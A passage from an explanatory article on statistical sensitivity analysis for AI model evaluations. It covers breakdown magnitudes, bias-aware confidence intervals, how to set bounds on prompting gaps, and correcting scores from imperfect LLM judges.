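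The third step corrects the initial estimate by adding *k′* times the amounts by which the conditions differ from zero in the data. For example, if the judge's grades average more than the initial estimate, the correction raises the estimate by an amount that depends on the judge's new weight. With this correction, the evaluator does not have to refit the whole model for each *M*.

In the second step, the evaluator needs to compute the list of best trade-offs between bias and variance only once. Doubling *M* doubles the worst-case bias of every possible sensitivity, so the list stays the same, and the evaluator moves along it as *M* increases.

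### Small failures and large ones

Armstrong and Kolesár divide *c* by √*n* to get useful approximations from large-sample theory, which describes what happens as *n* grows without limit. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so it would vanish next to a bias of fixed size, and the theory couldn't describe how the two combine. Dividing by √*n* makes the bias shrink at the same rate, so the two keep the proportions they have in the actual data. Armstrong and Kolesár are explicit that they don't believe an assumption becomes more nearly true as the data grow. A bad prompt, for example, doesn't improve when the evaluator adds questions.

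Econometricians call this *local misspecification*. Under *global misspecification*, the failure stays the same size as the sample grows. The evaluator still chooses *M* in score points for the test at hand and doesn't need to think in terms of *c*. A bias of 6 points corresponds to *c* = 120 with 400 questions and to about 380 with 4,000.

The word "local" does matter in another way, because the method assumes that the estimate changes linearly with each failure. This is true for an average score or a weighted mixture of averages, so the worst-case bias is exact at any size. For other quantities, the linear approximation is accurate only close to the original estimate.

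Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of 400 attempts at a task, or about once every 10 attempts, and the evaluator concludes that it needs fewer than 20 attempts per success. A lenient grader may have inflated the success rate. A bias of 5 points would be enough to overturn the conclusion, because a true rate of 5% means 20 attempts per success. A linear approximation puts the threshold at 10 points, because near a 10% success rate each point of bias changes the number of attempts per success by about one. But a bias of 10 points would mean that the model never succeeds. With sampling error included, the correct *M\** is 2.5 points, while the linear approximation gives 7.5.

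For failures too large for the straight line, Armstrong and Kolesár describe a slower method that doesn't depend on it. The evaluator takes each failure that *M* allows, corrects the data as if that were the true one, and computes an ordinary confidence interval. The final interval contains every value that falls in at least one of these intervals. If the true failure is no larger than *M*, one of the corrections must be right, so the final interval contains the true value at least as often as an ordinary interval does. The economists Timothy Conley, Christian Hansen and Peter Rossi had proposed a version of this method in 2012.

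In the lenient-grader example, the evaluator would try every bias from 0 to *M* points, subtract each from the 10%, and find the range of attempts compatible with what remains. This is easy with one number, but in a large model it requires solving a difficult optimization problem for each *M*.

Armstrong and Kolesár prove that for one-sided limits, the union and the faster method agree in large samples when the failures are local. For two-sided intervals, the union of the usual ones has the fault described earlier. With a simple average, it extends the usual interval by *M* at each end, which makes it longer than necessary. The bias-aware interval is therefore a better fit for averages and small failures, and the union for a quantity that changes nonlinearly as the failure grows. To find out which case applies, the evaluator can correct the data for a bias of *M*, recompute the estimate,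 and check whether it moved by the amount predicted from *k*.

### Car prices

Armstrong and Kolesár tried their procedure on a well-known economic model of the American car market, which Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes published in 1995. The data cover 999 car models sold between 1971 and 1990. The procedure is applied to the average markup, the share of a car's price that exceeds the cost of making one more. Economists don't observe that cost, so they infer it from prices and sales.

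The inference uses 31 conditions to estimate 17 unknowns. Many of the conditions concern the features of other cars on the market, such as their size and horsepower. The model relies on an assumption that could easily be wrong, namely that these features affect a car's sales and price only through competition and have no direct effect on what buyers would pay for the car or what it costs to build.

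Armstrong and Kolesár let each of these features have a direct effect, measured as a percentage of the average car price. At *M* = 1, a typical increase in one of the features (one standard deviation) could change a buyer's willingness to pay, or the cost of production, by about 1% of that price. Buyers would pay between 2.2% and 10.0% of the average price for a similar increase in one of the car's own features, according to the original estimates. Armstrong and Kolesár therefore regard values of *M* from 1 to 2 as moderate.

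With the usual weights on the conditions, the estimated markup is 32.7%. If all the doubtful conditions can fail at *M* = 1, the interval around that estimate is too wide to be informative, but the best weights give an interval from 46.0% to 66.0%. Across the sets of conditions that Armstrong and Kolesár allowed to fail, reweighting shortened the interval by a factor of up to 3.4. The usual weights are heavy on conditions that are precise but easily biased, and moving weight away from them reduces precision only slightly.

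The new interval doesn't contain the old estimate of 32.7%, and the interval still excludes it even at *M* = 2. As *M* increases from zero, the estimated markup jumps around at first, then settles near 50% from about *M* = 0.4. In this case, allowing for error made the answer less certain, but it also suggests that the usual estimate was much too low.

### Plotting the interval against *M*

The data can't show how large *M* is, so Armstrong and Kolesár recommend plotting the interval for a range of values, or reporting the smallest *M* at which the finding fails. They advise against reporting the interval for only one value. Zou and Ding give similar advice. On the plot, *M\** is where the edge of the interval first touches the value that would overturn the conclusion.

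If the estimate and its weights stay fixed, the interval only gets wider as *M* grows, so a conclusion that fails at one value of *M* also fails at every larger value. Readers can then learn nearly as much from the number as from the plot. If the weights change with *M*, the estimate changes too, and reporting only the number can mislead readers.

In a variation on the earlier example, the human and judge grades now disagree, with the humans giving the model 66% and the judge giving it 58%. The evaluator wants to conclude that the model scores above 55% and chooses the best weight for each *M*.

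| *M* (points) | Combined estimate | Bias-aware interval | Is the whole interval above 55%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3% | 56.4% to 60.2% | Yes |
| 5 | 59.5% | 53.3% to 65.6% | No |
| 10 | 64.2% | 55.5% to 72.9% | Yes |
| 20 | 65.5% | 56.0% to 75.0% | Yes |

The conclusion first fails at *M* = 2.3, so the evaluator would report a breakdown magnitude *M\** of 2.3 points, which makes the conclusion seem fragile. But the conclusion holds again at *M* = 10, because most of the weight is then on the human grades, and their interval alone starts at 56.2%, which is high enough to support the conclusion without the judge. Readers can see this in the plot. If they are given only *M\**, they will probably think the conclusion depends on the judge having little bias.

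The evaluator can't pick whichever *M* gives the more convenient interval, because the 95% guarantee applies only to a value chosen without looking at the results. If the report has room for only one number, it is safer to fix the weights in advance and report *M\** for those weights.

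## Choosing the bound

For model A, which scored 60% on 400 questions against a threshold of 70%, *M\** came to 6.0 points. That is reassuring if the prompt can't plausibly have lowered the score by more than 3 points, but not if it could have lowered it by 10. So the evaluator needs a *bound*, the largest misspecification magnitude they are prepared to argue is plausible. Hu and Westling (2025), in *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes*, divide sensitivity analysis into four steps. The first three are calculations, and the last requires knowledge of the subject to judge whether the smallest failure that would change the conclusion is plausible.

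### Why the test results can't supply the bound

A single score is not enough to estimate the size of the failure, however many questions the evaluation has. A model with a true score of 60% that loses nothing to the prompt will get 60% of the questions right on average, and so will a model with a true score of 65% that loses 5 points.

With two sources of data, an evaluator can at least check whether they disagree. In the earlier grading example, human experts gave an average with a standard error of 5 points, and an AI judge gave one with a standard error of 1 point and an unknown bias. The evaluator might test whether the two averages differ, and allow for bias only if they do. If the judge scores 8 points too high on average, a test at the 5% level will miss this about 65% of the time. When it does, the evaluator reports a combined score that is 7.7 points too high on average, with a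 95% interval that extends only 1.9 points either side. Overall, the evaluator's 95% intervals contain the true score at most 35% of the time.

Armstrong and Kolesár prove that an evaluator who starts with a cautious bound can't get a much shorter interval by adapting it to the data. Even if an interval gets shorter when the data suggest that the failure is small, it must still be valid for every failure up to the bound. In large samples, the average length of such an interval is at least 71.7% of the length of the best bias-aware interval, even when the assumption holds perfectly.

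The limit is often tighter than that. The intervals in their study of car prices could be shortened by at most 15%. For a single score, the limit from their formula is even lower. With an allowance of 5 points, model A's interval extends 9.0 points either side of the estimate, and no valid procedure could shorten it by more than about 2% on average. Even these reductions are possible only if the evaluator correctly guessed the true score in advance and designed the interval to be short there.

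Armstrong and Kolesár show that an evaluator who sets no limit on how wrong the doubtful source could be, and lets the data decide whether to use it, can't do substantially better than by ignoring it. They cite a simulation by the economist Francis DiTraglia in which his own method of using the data to select sources gave wider intervals on average than using only the trusted sources.

These results assume that the failure can be equally large in either direction. When it can go only one way, as with an elicitation gap, there may be more room for improvement. But this doesn't help with a single score, because the two models above still produce the same results.

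### What the data can rule out

The data can show that a bound is too small, but not that it is large enough. Suppose an evaluator has two sets of tasks meant to measure the same ability. A model scores 60% on one and 68% on the other, each with a standard error of 2.45 points. The evaluator believes that neither score is off by more than *M* points.

If one score is *M* points too low and the other *M* points too high, the biases account for 2*M* points of the 8-point gap. Chance must account for the rest. The difference between the scores has a standard error of 2.45 × √2, or 3.46 points. The smallest plausible *M* is the one at which a gap of 8 points or more would occur 5% of the time:

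$$\Phi\left(\frac{8 - 2M}{3.46}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-8 - 2M}{3.46}\right) = 0.95$$

The solution is about 1.1 points, so the data reject any smaller bound at the 5% level. If both scores can only be too low, the biases can explain at most *M* points of the gap, and the lower limit on *M* doubles to about 2.2 points.

The bias could be well above the lower limit of 1.1 points, because the calculation attributes as much of the gap as possible to chance and assumes that the biases point in opposite directions. The limit also excludes any error that the two sets share. If a bad prompt lowered both scores by 12 points, the gap would still be 8 points and the lower limit would still be 1.1. If the two scores had been identical, the lower limit would have been zero, however large the shared error was.

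Armstrong and Kolesár call this limit *M*<sub>min</sub> and recommend reporting it beside the plot of the interval against *M*. In their study of car prices, a standard test of whether all 31 conditions hold gave a statistic of 426.7, far above the 5% critical value of 23.7, so at least some of the conditions are false. If every doubtful condition can fail, *M* has to be at least 1.13. That is slightly above the *M* = 1 used for their main interval for the average markup, so readers should also look at the intervals for larger values.

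The lower limit can also show that the evaluator is worried about the wrong assumption. If the only conditions that can fail are those about how rival firms' products affect what buyers will pay, *M* has to be at least 5.36, well above the values of 1 to 2 that Armstrong and Kolesár regard as moderate. It is easier to believe that several kinds of condition fail by smaller amounts.

A test that finds no violation of an assumption gives much weaker information. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, study how to estimate averages for groups of people from averages for places, such as using ZIP-code data to estimate how much pollution poor people breathe. In its simplest form, the usual assumption implies that poor people in Los Angeles and in rural Montana breathe equally polluted air on average. Adjusting for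 differences between places makes the assumption more believable but doesn't guarantee that it holds. McCartan and Kuriwaki provide a test of the assumption, but they recommend relying mainly on sensitivity analysis because the test has limited power to detect failures.

### Measuring the failure

The most direct way to get a bound is to collect new data on the assumption. For example, if a grader may make mistakes, experts can regrade a random sample of its work.

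Take the version of model A's test with 4,000 questions, where *M\** was 8.7 points. The grader marked 1,600 answers wrong. Experts recheck 100 of these at random and find that 3 were right. The 95% upper limit on the share of such mistakes is 7.6%. Since 40% of all answers were marked wrong, the score is at most about 3.0 points too low, well under *M\**. (The grader may also have marked wrong answers right, but correcting those would only move the score further below the threshold.)

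The upper limit has a 5% chance of being wrong. The confidence limit for the score has another 5% chance of error, so the conclusion has only a 90% guarantee. To get back to 95%, the evaluator can allow each limit a 2.5% chance of error, which raises the bound to 3.4 points.

When an audit is possible, it is usually the best source of a bound. It measures the failure in the same answers that produced the score, and the evaluator can make it more precise by regrading more answers. However, it shows only how often the grader disagrees with the experts. If both accept a plausible but wrong answer, the audit will miss the error. An audit of grading also doesn't test whether the prompt was any good.

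For an elicitation gap, the nearest equivalent is how much similar models gained when someone later tested them with better prompts or tools. Suppose an evaluator has five such cases, with gains of 3, 4, 4, 6 and 9 points. The largest gain is a better bound than the average of 5.2, because the bound should cover the largest plausible gain, not just a typical one. Model A's *M\** with 400 questions is 6.0, so the conclusion fails with a bound of 9 points, although it would hold with the average.

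Even 9 points may be too low. If model A is as likely as each of the five earlier models to have the largest gain, there is a one in six chance that its gain exceeds all of theirs. The evaluator would need 19 earlier models to bring this down to 5%.

The earlier models may not be a good guide either. A newer model might use tools much better, for example. The recorded gains are also only those that people found before they stopped looking. But people may mostly retest models they suspect of underperforming, which would make the recorded gains larger than usual.

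### Comparing with things already observed

When researchers can't measure how wrong an assumption is, they often compare the possible error with something similar that they can measure. In a medical study, for example, they can measure how strongly recorded characteristics such as age affect treatment and survival, then ask whether an unrecorded characteristic is likely to have stronger effects.

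Comparing unrecorded factors with recorded ones works best if the measure doesn't depend on units. Hu and Westling use measures that run from 0 to 1. One is the share of the remaining variation in survival that the unrecorded factors would explain. Age in years and blood pressure in millimeters of mercury have no common unit, but they can compare both with an unrecorded factor by the share of variation each explains.

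The statisticians Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett made this kind of comparison popular in 2020. One of their measures is the ratio

$$k = \frac{R^2_{\text{all}} - R^2_{\text{recorded}}}{R^2_{\text{recorded}}}$$

where *R*² is the share of the variation in treatment that a set of variables explains. Say that the recorded variables explain 20% of the variation in who gets the treatment, and that adding the unrecorded ones would raise this to 30%. Then *k* is 0.5, so the unrecorded variables add half as much as the recorded ones explain.

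An AI evaluator can do something similar with prompts. Suppose model A's score rose by 4 points when it had room to work step by step, by 2 with worked examples, and by 1 with a clearer answer format, and the final prompt includes all three. With *M\** at 6.0 points, the conclusion would fail only if the evaluator missed an improvement one and a half times as large as the best one found.

Another option is to compare *M\** with how badly the same assumption has failed in the past. Economists often estimate the effect of a new policy by comparing a place that adopted it with one that didn't, assuming that the two would otherwise have followed the same trend. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy, but the trends before it are on record. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth, who built on Armstrong and Kolesár's framework, let the trends diverge after the policy by up to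 some multiple of the largest divergence before it, so the breakdown magnitude is also a multiple. An AI evaluator might use the record of gaps between test scores and scores in real use. If this gap has never changed by more than 3 points from one model to the next, an *M\** of 6 points means that the conclusion would fail only if the gap changed by at least twice its largest past change.

A comparison of this kind is more reliable when the two things are more alike. If researchers start by recording the variables they think matter most, the unrecorded ones are probably weaker. But some variables are unrecorded because they are hard to measure, such as how ill a patient looked to the doctor, and these can be very important. Likewise, the evaluator who tried three improvements to the prompt probably began with the most promising, so a fourth improvement of the same kind is less worrying.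 But that gives little reassurance about a different kind of improvement, such as giving the model a search engine. Several small improvements could also add up to more than the largest one.

### When 1 is the wrong cutoff

If the measure is a ratio of unrecorded to recorded factors, 1 is a natural bound, and economists usually use it with Oster's δ.

Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, ask whether 1 really means "equally important" for such measures. They imagine a complete list of the variables that researchers could have recorded, from which chance picks the ones they did record. If it picks exactly half of them, neither half has any built-in advantage, and a sensible ratio should be close to 1. This leads to two requirements:

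- *Consistency*: if a random half of the variables is recorded, the size of the ratio gets ever closer to 1 as the number of variables grows.
- *Monotonicity*: the ratio settles above 1 if fewer than half of the variables are recorded, at 1 if exactly half are, and below 1 if more than half are.

Oster's δ fails both. Diegert and colleagues prove that even if a random half of the variables is recorded, δ can converge to any number, depending on how the variables are related. This happens because recorded and unrecorded variables are usually correlated. For example, a study might record people's education but not their income. Before comparing the two sets of variables, the calculation of δ removes from the unrecorded ones everything that the recorded ones can predict, and attributes this part to the recorded ones. It therefore treats the two sets differently even when chance alone decided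 which variables were recorded.

To see whether this matters in practice, Diegert and colleagues used data from a study of how the American frontier shaped later voting. They treated its 22 background variables as the complete list and calculated each measure for every possible choice of which ones to hide. The table shows how often each measure was at most 1 in size, which is supposed to mean that the hidden variables matter no more than the visible ones.

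| Variables left visible | Oster's δ at most 1 | Cinelli and Hazlett's *k* at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 22 | 28.7% | 99.9% |
| 11 of 22 | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| 3 of 22 | 49.5% | 0.0% |

Cinelli and Hazlett's ratio rises as more variables are hidden, as it should. It is almost always below 1 with only 3 variables hidden and never below 1 with 19 hidden. Oster's δ should also rise, but its median falls from 1.77 with 3 variables hidden to 1.02 with 19. δ also varies widely when half of the variables are hidden, with a quarter of its values below 0.47 and a quarter above 2.28.

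Choosing a different cutoff for δ wouldn't solve the problem, because the right cutoff depends on the unrecorded variables. Diegert and colleagues instead recommend a measure that meets both requirements. They prove that *k* meets them when the variables are all related to each other in the same weak way, and the frontier data suggest that it also meets them in other cases.

This makes the number 1 meaningful, but it doesn't make 1 a good bound. Diegert and colleagues don't believe that chance decides what researchers record, and use the idea only to compare measures. With a well-behaved measure, a breakdown value of 1.5 means that the unrecorded variables would have to matter more than the recorded ones for the conclusion to fail, and someone still has to argue that they don't.

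AI evaluators can do the same exercise. If they have tried 20 prompts, they can hide 10 at random, calculate a bound from the other 10, and see how often a hidden prompt's result exceeds it. A bound that often fails on prompts they already have is unlikely to hold for new ones. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the hidden prompts came from the same people as the visible ones.

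### The chance of detecting the failure

Some failures are so large that a test would almost certainly have detected them. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed judging a failure's size by how likely it is to be detected from the data, and Stéphane Bonhomme and Martin Weidner adopted this approach in *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification*. Armstrong and Kolesár suggest using it to help interpret *M*. The approach is useful because a probability means the same thing for any assumption, whether the failure is measured in score points, error rates or hours.

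Suppose an evaluator compares the original prompt with a rewritten one, using 400 new questions for each. A test at the 5% level has an even chance of detecting a difference of 6.8 points. If the evaluator uses 6.8 as the bound, model A's conclusion fails, because *M\** is 6.0. With 4,000 questions for each prompt, the difference that the test has an even chance of detecting falls to 2.1 points. *M\** at that sample size is 8.7, so the conclusion appears to hold.

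That is reasonable if the only worry is the difference between these two prompts, because the evaluator has learned more about it. But an error shared by both prompts doesn't affect the comparison, so the test is no more likely to detect it with 4,000 questions than with 400. A low chance of detecting such an error is therefore no reason to think it is small.

Measuring all failures by how hard they are to detect causes a further problem when several sources of data may be wrong, because it allows each source to be wrong in proportion to its sampling error. In the grading example, the human average could be off by five times as many points as the judge's, only because the humans graded fewer answers. Armstrong and Kolesár show that the best weights are then the usual ones, whatever the value of *M*. The judge would therefore keep 96% of the weight, even though it is the source the evaluator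 distrusts.

The chance of detection is therefore more useful for describing a bound than for choosing one. If the bound is 7 points, a reader may want to know that the evaluator's checks would have missed a failure of that size about half the time.

### Expert judgment

When there is nothing to audit and no good comparison, the evaluator has to ask experts. "Could the prompt have been much better?" invites a vague answer. It is better to ask each expert for a number, in points, that they think the elicitation gap has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and for their reasons. If the experts answer separately before discussing the question, the first or most senior person to speak has less influence on the others. The evaluator can also ask them about earlier models whose gaps are now known, and check whether those gaps exceed the experts' 5% figures much more often than 5% of the time.

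Experts can consider things that haven't happened yet, such as a new tool that would help this model in particular. However, people are often too sure of their estimates, and the experts on a model may work for the company that wants to release it. The evaluator should report the individual answers as well as any average, since a panel that answers 3, 4 and 15 points has the same average as one that answers 7, 7 and 8 but disagrees much more.

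The experts' range can also serve as the unit for measuring error. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (Alegre Canton, 2026) studies economic models in which researchers must fix some numbers by assumption before estimating the rest. Because the fixed numbers have different units, one example measures each error as a share of that number's plausible range, which runs from the 0.5% point to the 99.5% point of a distribution chosen by earlier researchers. One number has a range of 0 to 0.98 and another has a range of 0 to 0.35, so a 10% error is 0.098 for the first and 0.035 for the second.

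Expressing *M\** as a percentage of its plausible range makes different assumptions comparable, but the result depends on the range chosen, as Alegre Canton acknowledges. If experts think an elicitation gap could be anywhere from 0 to 15 points, model A's *M\** of 6.0 is 40% of the range. If they think it couldn't exceed 8 points, the same *M\** is 75% of the range. If an evaluator reports only the percentage, readers can't see which range the experts judged plausible.

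Alegre Canton also shows that researchers can sometimes avoid the assumption that is hardest to bound. In a model of firms entering and leaving a market, researchers can't determine all three costs from the data, so they fix one by assumption. Of 14 earlier studies, 10 fixed the value of a closing firm's assets and 4 fixed the cost of staying in business. When researchers estimate how a tax affects firms' decisions, an error in the asset value matters much less than an error in the cost of staying in business. An AI evaluator who can't agree with critics about the grader's accuracy might likewise switch to tasks that a computer can check automatically.

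### The cost of being wrong

The bound is a claim about how wrong an assumption could be, and its truth doesn't depend on what happens if the model is released. Missing a dangerous capability can do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards, but if evaluators raise the bound for that reason, a reader who sees "15 points" can't tell whether they think a 15-point gap is plausible or only want to be careful.

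Accounting for how bad each mistake is in the decision rule is clearer. Suppose wrongly leaving out the safeguards is 9 times as bad as adding them needlessly, and let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold. Leaving them out then has an expected loss of 9*p* and adding them has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so leaving them out is better only if *p* is below 10%. If the mistake is 99 times as bad, *p* has to be below 1%. Some AI companies deal with the same problem by keeping a safety buffer between the test result that triggers action and the capability level they consider dangerous.

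Almost any failure is possible, so calling a gap "implausible" means that its probability is low enough to ignore, and how low that is depends on the stakes. An evaluator can address this by reporting several bounds, each with its probability, instead of a single bound without one. In the version of model A's test with 40,000 questions, sampling error hardly matters and *M\** is 9.6 points. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the elicitation gap exceeds 6 points and a 1% chance that it exceeds 14. Two people who agree on these estimates can then make different decisions, because the conclusion is good enough for someone who can accept a 10% risk but not for someone who can accept only 1%.

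### Fixing the bound before *M\** is known

The examples in this section gave several possible bounds for model A's elicitation gap. The strongest improvement to the prompt was worth 4 points, earlier models gained 5.2 points on average, and the largest gain was 9. There are reasonable arguments for each. An evaluator who already knows that *M\** is 6.0 can choose either of the first two if they want to release the model, or the third if they want to delay it. They could do so honestly, because people easily believe arguments for the conclusion they want.

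The evaluator should therefore write down the bound, its unit, the evidence behind it and the probability of exceeding it before scoring the model. If the bound depends on an audit, the plan should say how many answers the experts will check and how the result will determine the bound. The evaluator can then do the audit later, with no freedom in how to interpret it. The evaluator should also choose the data in advance. Armstrong and Kolesár point out that their limits also rule out selecting sources by whether the resulting estimate looks plausible. An evaluator who drops a set of tasks because the score on it seems too high loses the original guarantee.

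An evaluator who fixes the bound in advance should still raise it if the results show that it was too small. For example, if the bound had been 1 point for the two task sets that gave 60% and 68%, the lower limit of 1.1 would show that it was too small. The evaluator should then raise it by more than a tenth of a point, since the lower limit is only the smallest value consistent with the data. Agreement between the two sets wouldn't justify lowering the bound, because they could share the same error. A new audit could justify a smaller one, as long as the evaluator also reports the old bound and says when and why it changed.

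Sometimes *M\** is already public, for example when an outside researcher examines a published evaluation. The researcher can then ask people who haven't seen the result to set the bound. Those people need to know the tasks, the prompt and how the grading worked, but not the score or the threshold.

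## When an AI judge grades the answers

In the earlier examples, a judge's bias was a fixed number of points. A real judge's bias depends on its error rates on right and wrong answers, and on how many of each the model gives.

### From the true pass rate to the observed one

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of right answers that it marks right, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. Write *q*₁ for the sensitivity, *q*₀ for the specificity, θ for the model's true pass rate and *p* for the pass rate that the judge reports. Right answers that the judge passes make up *q*₁θ of the total. Wrong answers that it passes by mistake make up (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ). Adding the two gives

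$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) = (q_1+q_0-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0)$$

The table applies this to two judges. The strict one has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The lenient one has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.70, and is an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

| True pass rate | Strict judge reports | Lenient judge reports |
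|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 36% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 84% |

Both judges overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. The lenient judge's errors cancel when the true pass rate is 75%, and the strict judge's when it is 33%. The same judge can therefore look unbiased on one model and be badly biased on a better or worse one.

### Correcting the score

If the evaluator knows both error rates, solving the equation for θ recovers the true pass rate:

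$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It requires the sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1. A judge that passes every answer has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, which add up to exactly 1, and its grades contain no information about how many answers are correct.

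Suppose the strict judge graded the 4,000-question version of model A's test and passed 60% of the answers. The corrected score is (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 64.7%. The threshold is still 70%, so the margin for the conclusion "A is below the threshold" shrinks from 10 points to 5.3.

The evaluator usually has to estimate the error rates too, by having people grade a *calibration set* of answers that the judge also grades. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty from this step. With *n* answers under test, and a calibration set of *m*₁ right answers and *m*₀ wrong ones, the standard error of the corrected score is approximately

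$$SE = \frac{1}{q_1+q_0-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}}$$

The three terms under the root come from the choice of questions, the estimated sensitivity and the estimated specificity. Dividing by *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1 magnifies all of them, and a poor judge magnifies them a lot. Here are the results for model A with 100 right and 100 wrong answers in the calibration set:

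| Questions | SE if the error rates are known (points) | SE if they are estimated (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 4,000 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 40,000 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

Beyond a few thousand questions, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. With 4,000 questions, the 95% upper limit on A's score is 64.7 + 1.645 × 2.6, or 69.0%. That leaves about 1 point for an elicitation gap, down from an *M\** of 8.7 points when the grading was assumed to be perfect. The correction accounts for 4.7 points of the drop, and uncertainty about the judge accounts for the other 3.

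Choosing the calibration answers well recovers a little of this. Model A gives more right answers than wrong ones, and the strict judge makes more mistakes on right answers, so sensitivity matters more than specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling a small pilot set, perhaps 10 answers of each kind, and using the result to decide how to divide the rest. For model A, the best split would be about 143 right answers and 57 wrong ones, which would reduce the standard error from 2.6 points to 2.4.

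Some evaluators will borrow error rates from someone else's study of the same judge, assuming that those rates also apply to their own evaluation. The equation shows how wrong that assumption can be before the conclusion fails. If the specificity is 0.95, an observed 60% corresponds to a true 70% when the sensitivity is 0.836. *M\** is therefore 6.4 points of sensitivity, before any allowance for sampling error.

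Even evaluators who collect the labels themselves must assume that the judge's error rates are the same on the calibration and test answers. Lee and colleagues point out that their correction, unlike some rival methods, stays unbiased when the two sets come from different distributions. This is true if the sets differ only in their mix of right and wrong answers, because each error rate is calculated from only one kind. But if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot than those in the calibration set, the judge's specificity is lower on the test answers and the correction is biased. That is a real possibility when the calibration answers came from an older model.

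### When the errors differ between two systems

Comparisons look safer, because errors that affect both systems partly cancel. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both, the term 1 − *q*₀ drops out of the difference between their scores, and

$$\text{observed difference} = (q_1+q_0-1) \times \text{true difference}$$

With the strict judge, a true gain of 2 points appears as 1.7, which is still a gain but is harder to distinguish from luck.

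Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers what happens when the error rates are not the same. (The broader subject is whether a company can release a change to an AI product on the strength of such tests, without a trial on real users.) Suppose the current system has a true pass rate of 63% and a new version has 65%. The judge has a specificity of 0.95 for both. Its sensitivity is 0.90 for the current system but 0.87 for the new one, perhaps because the new one phrases its answers in an unfamiliar way. The judge then reports

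$$\text{current: } 0.90 \times 0.63 + 0.05 \times 0.37 = 58.55\%$$

$$\text{new: } 0.87 \times 0.65 + 0.05 \times 0.35 = 58.30\%$$

A 3-point difference in the judge's sensitivity has turned a true gain of 2 points into a measured loss of 0.25. That difference would not have alarmed anyone looking at the judge's overall accuracy.

To find the breakdown magnitude, let the sensitivity for the new system be lower by *d*. With equal sensitivities the observed gain would be 0.85 × 0.02, and the lower sensitivity removes a share *d* of the new system's right answers, which are 65% of the total. The observed gain is therefore 0.85 × 0.02 − 0.65*d*, and it reaches zero at

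$$M^* = \frac{0.85 \times 0.02}{0.65} = 0.026$$

or 2.6 points. This depends on which of the two error rates can differ:

| What may differ between the systems | Difference that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity only | 2.6 points |
| Specificity only | 4.9 points |
| Both, each by up to the same amount | 1.7 points |

Specificity matters less here because only 35% of the new system's answers are wrong. To hide the gain, the judge would have to catch 99.9% of the new system's mistakes, compared with 95% of the current system's. When most answers are wrong, specificity matters more than sensitivity. For true pass rates of 10% and 12%, a 14-point difference in sensitivity would cancel the gain, but so would a difference of only 1.9 points in specificity. Evaluators who test for rare dangerous abilities should therefore worry more about the judge's errors on failed attempts than on successful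 ones.

These calculations start from the true pass rates, which an evaluator doesn't have, but starting from the data is just as easy. Suppose the judge reports pass rates of 58.55% for the current system and 60.25% for the new one, and the evaluator concludes that the new one is better. If the error rates assumed for the current system are right, its true pass rate is 63%. The conclusion would be false if the judge's sensitivity were 0.017 / 0.63, or 2.7 percentage points, higher for the new system than for the current one, because the two true pass rates would then be equal. Ignoring sampling error, that is the *M\** to report.

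### Why more tasks do not help

With 1,000 tasks for each system, the observed lead of 1.7 points has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it isn't significant and *M\** is zero. With 20,000 tasks each, *M\** rises to 1.4 points of sensitivity, and with 200,000 it rises to 2.3. As with a single score, *M\** never exceeds its value without sampling error, which is 2.7 points here.

If the judge's errors are already large enough to reverse the result, adding tasks makes the wrong result more likely. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the true pass rates are 60% and 61.6%, and the judge is again 3 points less sensitive to the better system. With 1,000 tasks each, the better system scores lower 58% of the time. By the same model, 10,000 tasks would raise this to about 76% and 100,000 tasks to about 99%, because the observed difference gets closer to its long-run value, which puts the better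 system half a point behind.

Having people grade answers from both systems does help, because the evaluator can then estimate the judge's error rates separately for each, but it takes many labels. With 100 right answers from each system, the difference in sensitivity has a standard error of about 4.2 points, far too large to rule out a difference of 2.7. Even if the sample showed no difference, the evaluator would need about 670 right answers from each system to bring the 95% limit on the difference below 2.7 points.

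If labels on that scale are too expensive, the evaluator can at least bound how much the judge's error rates differ between the systems and report the range of true differences that this bound allows. Suppose the observed difference is −0.25 points, and neither error rate differs between the systems by more than 3 points. The true difference then lies between (−0.25 − 3) / 0.85 and (−0.25 + 3) / 0.85, or from −3.8 to +3.2 points. Even before accounting for sampling error, this range gives almost no indication of which system is better.

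A 3-point difference is plausible. Schultzberg cites evidence that language models favor their own output, and notes that replacing the model behind a product may change the judge's error rates, while a small edit to the prompt doesn't. If so, equal error rates are hardest to assume when the model is replaced, and those comparisons matter most.

### What the judgments alone can reveal

Estimating the judge's bias from its own output would take less work. Many evaluators try this with pairwise comparisons, in which the judge picks the better of two answers. AI judges often favor longer or more elaborate answers, so the evaluator adds length to the statistical model and subtracts its estimated effect.

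Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the data can't separate this bias from quality. The usual model, with length included, is

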